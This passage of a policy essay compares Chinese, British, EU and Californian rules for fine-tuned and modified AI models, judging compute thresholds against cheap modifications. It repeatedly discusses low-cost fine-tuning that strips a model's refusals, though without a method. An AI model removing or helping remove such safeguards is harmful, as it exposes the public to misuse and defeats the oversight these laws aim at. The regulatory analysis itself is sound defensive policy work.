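China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, regulate services offered to the public in mainland China. They apply to anyone who offers such a service, including a company that has fine-tuned someone else's open-weight model, but not to organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before launch. A company that only calls an already approved model through an API can usually complete a lighter registration.

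A Chinese technical standard from 2024 required a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of at least 300 questions that it shouldn't answer. It also required the company to plan for a new assessment after important updates, which comes closer than the American laws do to a check after modification. However, much of what Chinese regulators look for is political content, so a pass is weak evidence that a model would refuse to help with pathogens. The rules also don't cover someone who runs a modified model privately.

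The United Kingdom's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool that someone has made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. The offence covers possession at home and carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison. It depends on the tool's purpose, regardless of the amount of compute. The definition of a tool includes electronic information, so a small LoRA adapter can qualify without any software around it. By contrast, it is unclear whether the EU's nudification ban applies to someone who publishes only weights.

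A purpose test works here because nobody has a legitimate reason to sell or keep such a tool, and its training data will often show what it is for. The government still had to add a way to authorise AI companies and charities to test whether models can produce these images, because the testing could itself break the law. Purpose would be much harder to judge for models that don't refuse requests, because both security researchers and criminals use them.

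The table applies these rules to four modifications.

| Modification | EU one-third criterion | SB 53, counting only the modifier's compute | SB 53, counting the original compute too | UK offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $29 job that removes refusals from the 70-billion-parameter model | No | No | No | No |
| A similar small job on a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations | No | No | Yes | No |
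| 6 trillion tokens of a new language, added to the 70-billion-parameter model | Yes | No | No | No |
| Small image model fine-tuned to produce child abuse images | No | No | No | Yes |

The EU criterion covers the language fine-tuning job, which is probably the least dangerous of the four. It does not cover the other three, which remove refusals or create an abuse tool.

### The case for counting compute anyway

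The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy but likes that it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that companies can estimate fairly easily. It also thinks nobody could write a precise list of the abilities that make a model general-purpose.

A company also knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts, but it can't measure a modified model's refusals until the model exists. Fraser and colleagues found that changing only the random seed could move such a score by nine percentage points. A law based on that score could therefore cover a firm one week but not the next. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's yearly review of SB 53 to take these concerns into account, with a preference for definitions that are simple, that people can apply before training and that outsiders can verify.

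A high threshold also spares small firms the need for a lawyer. The hospital-software firm can multiply three numbers and see that it is hundreds of thousands of times below the threshold. A threshold used this way determines who needs closer review, and other rules can cover cheap but dangerous changes.

The figure still has to be in the right place, and here the evidence has recently got worse for the American laws.

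### What Anthropic disclosed about its models

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. In a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to a clarification on social media. A commenter on the post pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have exceeded 10^26 operations.

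Many of the best models of 2026 are therefore not "frontier models" under SB 53. Anthropic stays covered if it has trained even one model above the threshold, but some duties apply model by model. For example, LexBlog notes that developers don't have to report critical safety incidents involving models below the threshold.

The disclosure also makes the dispute over fine-tuning less important than it looked in 2025. Even if the original compute counts, SB 53 covers a modifier only when the total exceeds 10^26 operations, and few open-weight models are likely to be near that. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro activates 104 billion parameters for each token, so by the usual formula Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26, more than ten times as many as in the worked example. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, but SB 53 probably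 does not cover someone who fine-tunes it, whether or not the original compute counts.

The EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 operations, is ten times lower and works better. Kimi K3.1 Pro would exceed it with about 16 trillion tokens. But a lower threshold draws the objection that it covers too many companies. In October, David Sacks objected to a draft federal bill written by Anthropic that used 10^25. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as warning that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". At the lowest rental rate, 10^25 operations cost about $19 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. The separate revenue and spending conditions in Anthropic's published framework would exempt most start-ups, but a compute threshold alone would not.

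Both complaints can be true because the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. The EU's one-third criterion partly avoids this problem, since the threshold falls automatically when developers need less compute to train the original model. But it doesn't adjust for better fine-tuning methods, and modifications can already improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, for less than 1 per cent of the original training cost.

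Kaplan was discussing another measure, pre-training loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed as a basis for common limits on AI development. It measures how well a model predicts text at the end of pre-training, the first stage of training. It might help set limits for original developers, but it would be little use for modified models because it doesn't reflect anything done to a model after that stage.

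### Possible repairs

One fix is to lower the EU's fraction from a third to 15 per cent. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the threshold would fall to about 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2.25 trillion tokens. This would cover more companies whose modifications are close to new pre-training, which the original developer is unlikely to have foreseen. The threshold would still be 225,000 times the size of the $29 job, so it would not cover cheap removal of safeguards.

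A risk-based test could cover cheap modifications. In 2025, experts advising California argued that fixed thresholds are both too narrow and too broad, according to Farella Braun + Martel's summary, *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*. The experts would also consider what a model can do, who has access to it, where people use it and how it behaves under attack. A small model that helps design malware would get scrutiny, while a large one that analyses company data might not. This test is closer to what legislators care about, but someone has to do the assessment. Hacker and Holweg's hybrid test has the same difficulty because it relies on those who modify models to assess their own work.

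A third option is to attach duties to companies instead of models. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. It would cover any organisation that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. Curl suggests that California combine the two approaches by counting a model's total compute but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business, which would include Google but not Airbnb.

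Kaplan's disclosure strengthens the case for this approach. A company like Anthropic would stay covered however efficient its training became, and its duties could extend to every model it trains or modifies. But SB 53 identifies large developers by total revenue, and Out of Control notes that about 9,100 American companies, including banks and retailers, had sales above $500 million in 2024. The newsletter also rightly points out that a powerful model is no safer because a small company trained it. A test that applies only to companies also wouldn't cover a person who removes a model's refusals at home.

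### Choosing a line for each kind of oversight

Compute thresholds work best for overseeing original developers, who are few and plan their training runs in advance. The American threshold of 10^26 operations needs to be lowered or supplemented with a test based on AI spending. The EU guidelines also give a reason to require worst-case fine-tuning before release. The Commission makes large modifiers responsible partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such big changes will affect systemic risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee much of the effect of smaller changes, of which removing refusals is the most foreseeable.

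Existing law provides very little basis for overseeing people who modify models. The one-third criterion is worth keeping for the rare company that retrains a model on a huge scale, preferably with the lower fraction. For cheap changes, a rule has to depend on what the modifier did or knew. A general ban on removing refusals would also apply to security researchers, so a narrower duty would be easier to defend. For example, the law could require anyone who deliberately removes a model's refusals and then publishes or sells it to label it clearly. That wouldn't stop criminals, but it would protect businesses that download such a model by mistake.

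Regulators can oversee deployment without a compute threshold. China's filing rules and the EU's nudification ban already apply to services built on modified models, however much compute the training used. A health regulator could likewise cover the clinic's chatbot by requiring a test of the finished product and another after each retraining, without measuring training compute.
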